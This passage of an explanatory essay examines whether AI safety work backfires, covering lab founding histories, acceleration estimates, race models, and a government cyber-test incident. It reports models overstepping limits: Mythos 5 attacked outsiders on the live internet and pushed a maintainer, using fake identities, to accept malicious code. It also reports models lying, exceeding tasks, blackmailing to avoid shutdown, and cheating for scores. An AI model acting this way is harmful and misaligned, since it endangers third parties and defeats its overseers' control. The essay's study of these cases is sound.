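These correlations show that scores on many safety tests would rise anyway as models became more capable, but they don't show that safety research speeds up AI. A team that raises such a score may have improved the model in general, which speeds up AI, or may have made a specific improvement that the next model would have had anyway. Ren and colleagues want safety researchers to concentrate on problems that general progress doesn't solve. Work on those problems is less likely to speed up AI and more likely to achieve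 something that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Christiano thought a better argument for harm than the one about feedback training was that people who cared about safety had helped train large language models in the first place. Concern about AI risk also helped create three of the companies that now build the most capable models.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, when few investors took that aim seriously. Legg considered AI the greatest risk of the century. That summer he and Hassabis spoke at a conference of the Singularity Institute, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had spent years warning that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel, whose fund became one of DeepMind's first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a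 co-founder of Skype who shared Yudkowsky's worries, also invested.

Concern about risk was more central to OpenAI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. That same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI that both Elon Musk and Sam Altman recommended. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that there was almost certainly no way to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety, gave it $30 million in 2017.

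Anthropic's founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI around the end of 2020, partly because they wanted a company that put more weight on safety. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was right that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding.

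Some people had warned that adding developers could be dangerous. In 2013 Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model in which an extra team competing to build AI could make a disaster more likely. When OpenAI announced that it meant to share its research, the blogger Scott Alexander objected within days. He feared that sharing would let careless developers keep up with careful ones, who would then have no time for safety. Both warnings were more about competition than about speed. There was also a famous precedent for a warning about a technology leading to its development. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and the American programme that grew out of the letter built one first.

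OpenAI's founders therefore went ahead despite a warning, reasoning that someone would build the technology anyway. DeepMind's case looks more like a failure to check for indirect effects. Nobody seems to have warned publicly in 2010 against introducing AI researchers to investors, but anyone could have asked how ambitious people respond when they hear that a technology will be immensely powerful. By 2021, Anthropic's founders could look at what had happened to OpenAI. The size of the effect was much harder to foresee than its direction. In 2015, the transformer, the design on which nearly all language models now rely, didn't exist, and OpenAI had no plan to sell a chatbot.

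Much of the progress since then would probably have happened without these companies. Researchers at the University of Toronto produced the 2012 result that persuaded the field to pursue neural networks. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and chip makers had already developed the processors needed for this work, originally for video games. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have built models like GPT-3 within a few years, but it might have waited longer to release them, as it did with LaMDA. It seems plausible that the companies' absence would have delayed progress by several months to a few years, but not by decades. This estimate is only a judgement, and it leaves out how the companies affected one another.

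Adding up everyone's contribution would also be a mistake. One of Christiano's commenters gave the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started a company without the other. Each founder made a difference equal to the whole company, so adding the two differences together counts the company twice. Yudkowsky's introduction, Thiel's money and Hassabis's work may all have been necessary for DeepMind in the same way.

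### Measuring acceleration inside a company

The best recent evidence on the speed of AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

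*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a score that combines many benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

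Few people had expected this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a survey METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. They were forecasting a different measure, so METR's result doesn't settle whether their forecasts were right.

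A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Capabilities improve through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose, for illustration, that computing power used to contribute 0.4 of each unit of progress and better methods 0.6. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, total progress can double only if the contribution of better methods rises from 0.6 to 1.6, or about 2.7 times. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of

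2.7² ≈ 7.

Cotra's own range is four to nine, or perhaps ten after allowing for the easy ideas running out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with this. But in May METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate such effects on their own work.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

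The public can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The explanation is plausible, because rivals could use details of how the company speeds up its research. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to withhold those details, and outsiders can't judge whether every deletion was necessary. METR could at least disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on them.

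### Does automation speed up safety research too?

If AI assistance sped up safety research as much as everything else, faster progress would be less worrying. As of March 2026, nobody had good data on whether it did, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026). The paper suggests that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its bad behaviour can make a failed safety technique look successful.

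METR's later tests give some support to that suspicion. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models keep improving quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check, but remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, which is a normal part of safety work, its staff considered none of them useful. But plenty of safety research consists of programming and experiments, which AI systems do well.

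Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to find out. Companies could test AI systems separately on safety and capabilities research, and survey both kinds of team about how much faster they work. Randomised trials would be more reliable but take much more effort. Companies could also report how many researchers they employ and how they divide their computing power.

None of these measurements would isolate how much of the acceleration is due to safety work. METR estimated the contribution of AI assistance, not of safety work. The comparisons that Chan and colleagues propose would show which kind of research is moving faster, but not how much capabilities research gains from safety research. To find that out, someone would have to trace which developers used particular safety techniques and estimate when those developers would otherwise have had something as good.

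The closest thing to such an estimate is still Christiano and Habryka's exchange of guesses, mostly about one product. The weeks they argued over are few compared with what METR measured, since a year of progress at twice the old rate puts a company a year ahead of its old schedule. But safety work may have contributed to that year too, because the models now speeding up Anthropic's research were trained partly on feedback, and Anthropic's founders were worried about AI risk.

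## Do safety measures intensify or calm the race between developers?

Safety work may affect how developers compete as well as how fast the whole field moves. A race effect is a change in how much competing developers or states sacrifice safety for speed, and safety work may increase or reduce that sacrifice. If a new technique makes every system less dangerous, developers may build more powerful systems than they would otherwise have dared to. They may instead slow down together if a new test reveals the same danger to all of them. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models, in which researchers assume what developers want and work out what those developers would do.

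### Why rivals take fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest race model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. It chooses a level of precaution, *s*, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

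Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

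(If this exceeds 1, the team takes every precaution.) With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 0% for two teams and 60% for five.

In this model, the race calms when precautions slow teams down less. If a new technique cuts the slowdown from each precaution by a third, the effect is the same as raising *μ* from 1 to 1.5, and the risk for two hostile teams falls from 50% to 25%. But the teams in the model are all building the same thing, so they can't respond to better safety techniques by building something more dangerous, as real companies can.

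### How developers can use up a safety gain

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity less dangerous. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies of other safety measures found little or no such effect, but it could be slow to appear because people need time to notice that they are safer and change their habits.

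A model with only one company shows how the effect works. Outsiders do an amount of safety work, *S*, and the company then chooses how capable a system to release, *C*. The probability that the system does not cause a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The company values a catastrophe at 0 and a good outcome at *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of a world without the system. It therefore chooses *C* to maximise

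e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or no system if *S* is smaller than *k*. Each extra unit of safety work leads the company to add a unit of capability. The table shows what happens if *k* is 1 and the company gains nothing from capability above 3.

| Safety work | Capability the company chooses | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 3 | 2 | 49% |
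| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 16 | 3 | 17% |

Up to 4 units, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, which is a backfire in the strict sense. The company is acting rationally, because it accepts the extra danger in return for a much more capable system. Beyond 4 units, it has no reason to add capability, so further safety work lowers the risk. Aviation probably followed a similar path. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Once people were flying as much as they wanted, better engineering saved lives.

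Between these extremes, the company uses up only part of the gain. Suppose safety work rises from 3 units to 8. If the company kept its capability at 2, the risk would fall from 49% to 22%. But it raises its capability to 3, which cancels about a third of the improvement, so the risk falls only to 31%.

Safety work can backfire here only if the company prefers a world without its system to a catastrophe, which is easy to believe. If it were indifferent between them, the risk would stay at 63% however much safety work anyone did, until the company reached its limit. The company must also be releasing a much less capable system than it would if safety were no concern. The third condition, which is built into the formula, is that safety work helps at every level of capability. A technique that protects only the modest system a company was about to release gives it no reason to release a stronger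 one.

### Adding competitors

Robert Trager and colleagues built a model in which several developers face this choice at once. Each picks a point on a curve that shows the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough lifts the curve, so a system with the same performance is safer. But each developer can instead use the breakthrough to get more performance at the old level of safety, and has a reason to if its rivals might.

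Modeling Cooperation, a group that turned this model into a web tool, explains that competition can wipe out the whole benefit. It can't do so when developers are already at a performance boundary, where going further is prohibitively expensive. There, a safety improvement always lowers the risk. So safety research is most dependable when companies are reckless, because reckless companies have already taken all the performance they can get. Small improvements are least dependable when companies are somewhat careful. (The model leaves out the possibility that safety research itself pushes the boundary outwards.)

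The total risk can even rise, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. The one-company model looks more alarming partly because it builds in the first assumption. It shows that a backfire is possible but is poor evidence that one is likely. A partial offset seems more likely.

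A newer model suggests that the kind of safety progress matters too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI. A safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold.

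Suppose the chance of disaster per year is the same however far above the threshold the leader goes. Pacing is then worth more to the two firms than racing if that yearly risk is greater than

(1 − *g*) × *m*,

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed and *m* is how fast profits grow when both firms race. If *m* is 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the firms do better by pacing when the yearly risk is above 5%. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, they do better when it is above 2%, because pacing now costs them less growth. (These inputs are invented.) Either firm may still be tempted to break away, and Fudenberg and Koh find that even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

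In their model, safety work can calm the race or intensify it. It makes pacing more attractive when it raises the level of capability people can handle, but it makes racing more attractive when it reduces the danger of going beyond that level, because fear of disaster is what restrains the firms.

### Agreeing about the danger

All these models assume that developers know how dangerous their systems are, or at least agree about it. In reality they disagree, so the developer who worries least may be the one who goes ahead. Suppose five companies are considering a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each would release it if they thought the risk was below 10%. If their estimates are 5%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 35%, one company releases the system even though the average estimate is correct. If better tests bring all the estimates to between 17% and 23%, none of the companies releases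 it.

Much technical safety work reduces risks and also teaches people how large they are, which makes it a good reply to the worry about risk compensation. Such work helps most when companies are holding back, which is also when risk compensation is most likely. But it calms the race only if companies have been underestimating the danger. If a frightened company concludes from a test that its system is safer than it thought, it will speed up, and whether that is bad depends on whether the test is accurate.

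### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Evidence about rivals' capabilities, as distinct from evidence about danger, can make a race worse. In the example with two hostile teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 50% risk of disaster when neither team knows anything about capabilities. The risk rises to 67% if each team knows only its own capability, or if both teams know both capabilities. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to skimp on precautions.

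Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied the same question for states competing over a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close. On balance, the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely.

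Fudenberg and Koh give another reason to favour openness. If a firm can keep new capabilities secret until it deploys them, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from breaking a tacit agreement to pace. The firms in their model can respond to each other over time, whereas the teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions once. Openness helps more when developers can see a rival's restraint and respond in kind. So publishing the capabilities of internal models would probably help if companies were trying to pace one another, but it could do harm in a close race that nobody expects to last long.

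### Computing power, subsidies and hostility

Governments can also influence a race by changing what developers pay for computing power. In the model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. A cheaper supply lets it do more of both. Whether that helps depends on *α*, how strongly safety responds to computing power; *β*, how strongly performance responds; and *θ*, how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by a factor *x*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

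*x*^(*α* − *θβ*).

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the developer quadruples its spending, starting from 4 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster, or an 80% chance. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds improve by a factor of 1.4 and the chance rises to about 85%. If *θ* is 2, the odds halve and the chance falls to 67%. So more expensive computing power makes identical developers safer only when safety gets harder fast enough. Nobody has measured *θ* for the most capable AI systems.

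Subsidising one developer can calm the race or intensify it, depending partly on the size of the subsidy. If it is large enough, the others can hardly compete, and the favoured developer can be very careful. A small subsidy may only bring two rivals closer together, so that both cut corners. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising a developer that is much more worried about safety than its rivals usually helps, while subsidising one that is only somewhat more worried often does harm. People who want to fund the most careful company, as some of Anthropic's early investors did, therefore have to judge how much more careful it really is.

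Hostility matters as well as resources. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe analyse two states, one of which is behind in developing a risky technology. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use the technology unless it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the gap is smaller, the laggard deploys the technology despite the risk, and helping it catch up would lower the risk to both. The paper also finds that when neither state is deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation weakens or reverses the benefit of making those technologies safer. As in the simpler models, safety measures are least reliable when fear is already deterring people.

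The number of competitors matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose more from AGI than it gains. A firm that dropped out would still suffer in a catastrophe that another firm caused, so it may as well try to win.

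Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the same number of firms. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because they can pursue both safety and speed. A limit on computing power could therefore increase risk when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many.

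### How people behaved in a laboratory race

There is much less evidence about how people behave in a race than about how models predict they would behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. A player who won or tied the race could suffer a setback, and each Unsafe choice they had made raised the chance of this, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round.

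Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found almost no difference between the 60% and 90% groups. This is weak evidence against risk compensation, because people in the less dangerous version of the race did not take more chances. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, also didn't predict their choices.

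The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis that the researchers did after their predictions failed. In 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the other player's last move. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly 80% to 90% higher if the other player had just done so. The evidence that falling behind makes Unsafe choices more likely is weaker. In one of the two fullest analyses, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, provided both players had last chosen Safe. In the other, the effect was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. For participants who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds of choosing it again fell slightly with each step behind.

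If companies behave like these participants, one developer's recklessness spreads to others more readily than its fear of losing does, and visible restraint might spread in the same way as recklessness. But the comparison is loose, because a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The participants were also individuals making a few quick choices, without boards, investors or months to negotiate.

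### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check its controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

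The economist Li Gan analysed its likely effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). In Gan's model, three companies develop AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so with each month of delay, the companies know more about safety when they reach a given capability.

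Gan calculates how much an extra month would have to reduce the accumulated danger before a company would accept the delay. Under a rule that binds everyone, the figure is 0.25% a month, which covers the ordinary cost of waiting for profits. A racing company requires about 8.3%: 0.25% for waiting, 0.5% because it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, and 7.5% for the chance of beating its rivals. In the main scenario, the three companies use half their computing power on capabilities and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they take 69 months and the risk is 6%.

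The accord leaves companies' reasons to hurry unchanged, but its audits might lead them to do more or better safety work. Suppose a month of safety research produces 25% more knowledge. If companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the gain is lost. If audits instead pushed every company to raise the share it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to 54%, although the companies would then race as hard as the remaining computing power allowed. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, the risk would be 4%.

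In Gan's model, the accord can lower the risk without slowing the race, and if it works it makes the race a little faster. The finding that it doesn't slow the race is close to an assumption, because audits in the model can affect speed only through safety work. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a real auditor might delay a release or persuade a board that an AI model is more dangerous than its makers think. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so it may do little to create a shared view of the danger.

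The numbers are also illustrative. Gan takes the 75% risk from a scenario by another group, the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of competition so that companies choose to spend half their computing power on capabilities. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, a common rule still reduces the risk, to 4%, but the contest for the market explains less of the difference. If development takes less than about 13 months, no strength of competition leads companies to choose that half share. The partial offset is more believable than any particular percentage, because the safety-performance model that Trager and colleagues built on different assumptions also produces one.

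### When one company slows down

If each company prefers to race no matter what the others do, restraint by one company only helps its rivals. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the payoffs as supporters of a race between nations see them. If both sides hold back, each gets 3 units of value, and if both race, each gets 2. A side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with nothing. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this reasoning treats the other side's decision as fixed. They argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, while offers of cooperation make it less likely to.

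Researchers disagree about how rivals would respond if one company slowed down. In the Chicago model, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model with three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if winning the market is worth more than three times what each company would keep anyway, and they speed up if it is worth less. When one company almost stops, the others reduce the share of computing power they use for capabilities from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

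Events in the autumn of 2026 came closer to testing this question. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warned that commercial incentives could drive a "race to the bottom". Rival chief executives soon agreed, as Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh list Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among them.

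Agreement of this kind requires no sacrifice, and it came from people with something to gain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. These incentives don't make the proposal bad. The Chicago economists expect companies to support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because such rules relieve each company of the pressure to keep up.

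On 28 September, OpenAI then confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Holding back a model is harder to dismiss as talk. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had found high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

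The decision's effect on rivals is hard to tell. A company that launched a model in October would have been preparing it for months, so the launch wouldn't be evidence that the company was exploiting OpenAI's delay. Another company might give its safety team two more weeks and never mention it. The accord was clearly not a response to OpenAI's announcement, since it was signed the day after. To find out whether restraint spreads, outsiders would need to know when each company had planned to release its models and why it changed those plans.

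By early December, Amodei had published a second essay. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a legal speed limit among the essay's proposals and reports that Anthropic was taking voluntary action and that OpenAI also wanted to pace development. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This shows how much slowing down was left to do, but not that the company ignored its own advice, because much of the improvement came before the first essay.

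OpenAI's decision is also evidence about risk compensation. Safety work can lead a company to release something more dangerous only if safety concerns are holding it back. Critics of the idea have doubted that companies hold back much, but OpenAI did in this case. If researchers had found a quick way to make GPT-6.1 Astra less deceptive, OpenAI would presumably have released it in October, and part of the benefit of their work would have gone into deploying a more capable system sooner.

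## In what other ways has AI safety work backfired, or might it?

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its tests revealed, which is how safety testing is supposed to work. Two months earlier, a government safety test had put outsiders at risk. That government test is the best-documented case of AI safety work causing trouble in a way other than speeding up AI or intensifying competition. The evidence for other such ways consists of experiments on small models, a disputed political history, and untested arguments.

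### A safety test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well new AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it set seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, across 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model acted on the live internet against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm.

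AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, to measure the most a model could do. It had no system for monitoring the runs in real time, so three days passed before its general security monitoring detected anything. It also didn't instruct the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the challenge as one it couldn't solve within the rules, but the same behaviour appeared in runs without that mistake.

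AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had also had some warning, because OpenAI had disclosed an incident on 21 July, four days before this one began. AISI compared the two, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

After the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the run with a simulated internet and built 100 more simulated challenges. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders again, and so did other models. AISI could have run similar simulations before the incident, so it looks like nobody foresaw this harm, although a method for finding it existed. If the simulations had shown no attacks, the result would have been less informative, because models sometimes behave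 better when they recognise a test.

To try to explain the behaviour, Järviniemi and colleagues put as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person into the model's notes. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed, even though when they asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm somebody real. When they also told it explicitly not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model produces bad arguments that its targets are simulated and then goes ahead with the attack.

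Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same runs. According to Deutscher's *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (2026), Anthropic's hypothesis is a kind of "momentum", in which the model's notes and earlier actions implied that someone had approved what it was doing. The two explanations are compatible. Both concern the model, but AISI could have prevented the attack without understanding the model, by restricting its internet access.

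AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It later reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and resumed most of its work. The incident may turn out to have done more good than harm, because it exposed a dangerous tendency before it hurt anyone, though that depended partly on one maintainer reading the code carefully. Other testers need to learn the same lessons. Anthropic found that in some earlier tests, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left it connected.

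### Does writing about dangerous AI make AI more dangerous?

Language models learn from text that includes novels, news articles and research papers about AI systems that deceive or overthrow people. AI safety researchers wrote some of these works. A model might learn from such text that AI systems behave badly, and then behave that way itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means a system's tendency to act against its developers' intentions.

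Early in 2025, Anthropic researchers found some support for the idea. They trained a model on invented documents that described how AI systems cheat to get high scores but included no demonstrations of cheating. The model became somewhat more inclined to cheat, though ordinary safety training afterwards removed the worst of the behaviour.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran a more thorough experiment, training four versions of a small language model from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text and the second from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a dilemma. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each version thousands of questions with two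 possible answers, one of them misaligned. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned answer.

| Training text | Questions covered by the invented documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI made the model choose the misaligned answer less often, so existing writing about AI probably does some harm. But the filter removed science fiction and journalism as well as safety research, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from each.

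There is less reason to think that more writing about dangerous AI would make things worse. The extra documents about badly behaved AI raised the misaligned share by six points on the questions they covered and made no difference on the others. After Tice and colleagues trained all four versions to act as assistants, the one trained on those documents did better than the one trained on ordinary text. It may be easier to train a model out of bad behaviour if the model can already recognise it. In some later tests, documents about badly behaved AI improved models' behaviour about as much as documents about well-behaved AI.

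The experiment was also limited because Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and used models too small to carry out long tasks. A model that picks the right answer to a question may still act badly when carrying out a task, as Mythos 5 did. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* investigates how far this kind of training carries over, and so far the improvements on tests of scheming by AI agents look uneven.

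The most promising remedy is to add good examples rather than censor bad ones. The version trained on documents about well-behaved AI kept most of its advantage after the assistant training. When given a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The added documents lowered average scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Adding them near the end of training worked almost as well.

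Anthropic has used a similar remedy. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall that models from several companies had sometimes used blackmail in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then wrote training stories in which AI characters refuse to do such things and explain why. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the blackmail test. In a separate experiment, Anthropic found that training a model on documents about its intended behaviour made later training on examples more effective, whether there were 1,250 examples or 80,000.

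If safety writing from the 2000s and early 2010s has made today's models worse, hardly anyone could have foreseen it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, nobody was training large language models on most of the public web, so no experiment could have revealed the effect. People writing about AI risk today know this could happen, but they also know that developers can easily counter it, so it is a poor reason to stop discussing the risk in public.

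### Political backlash

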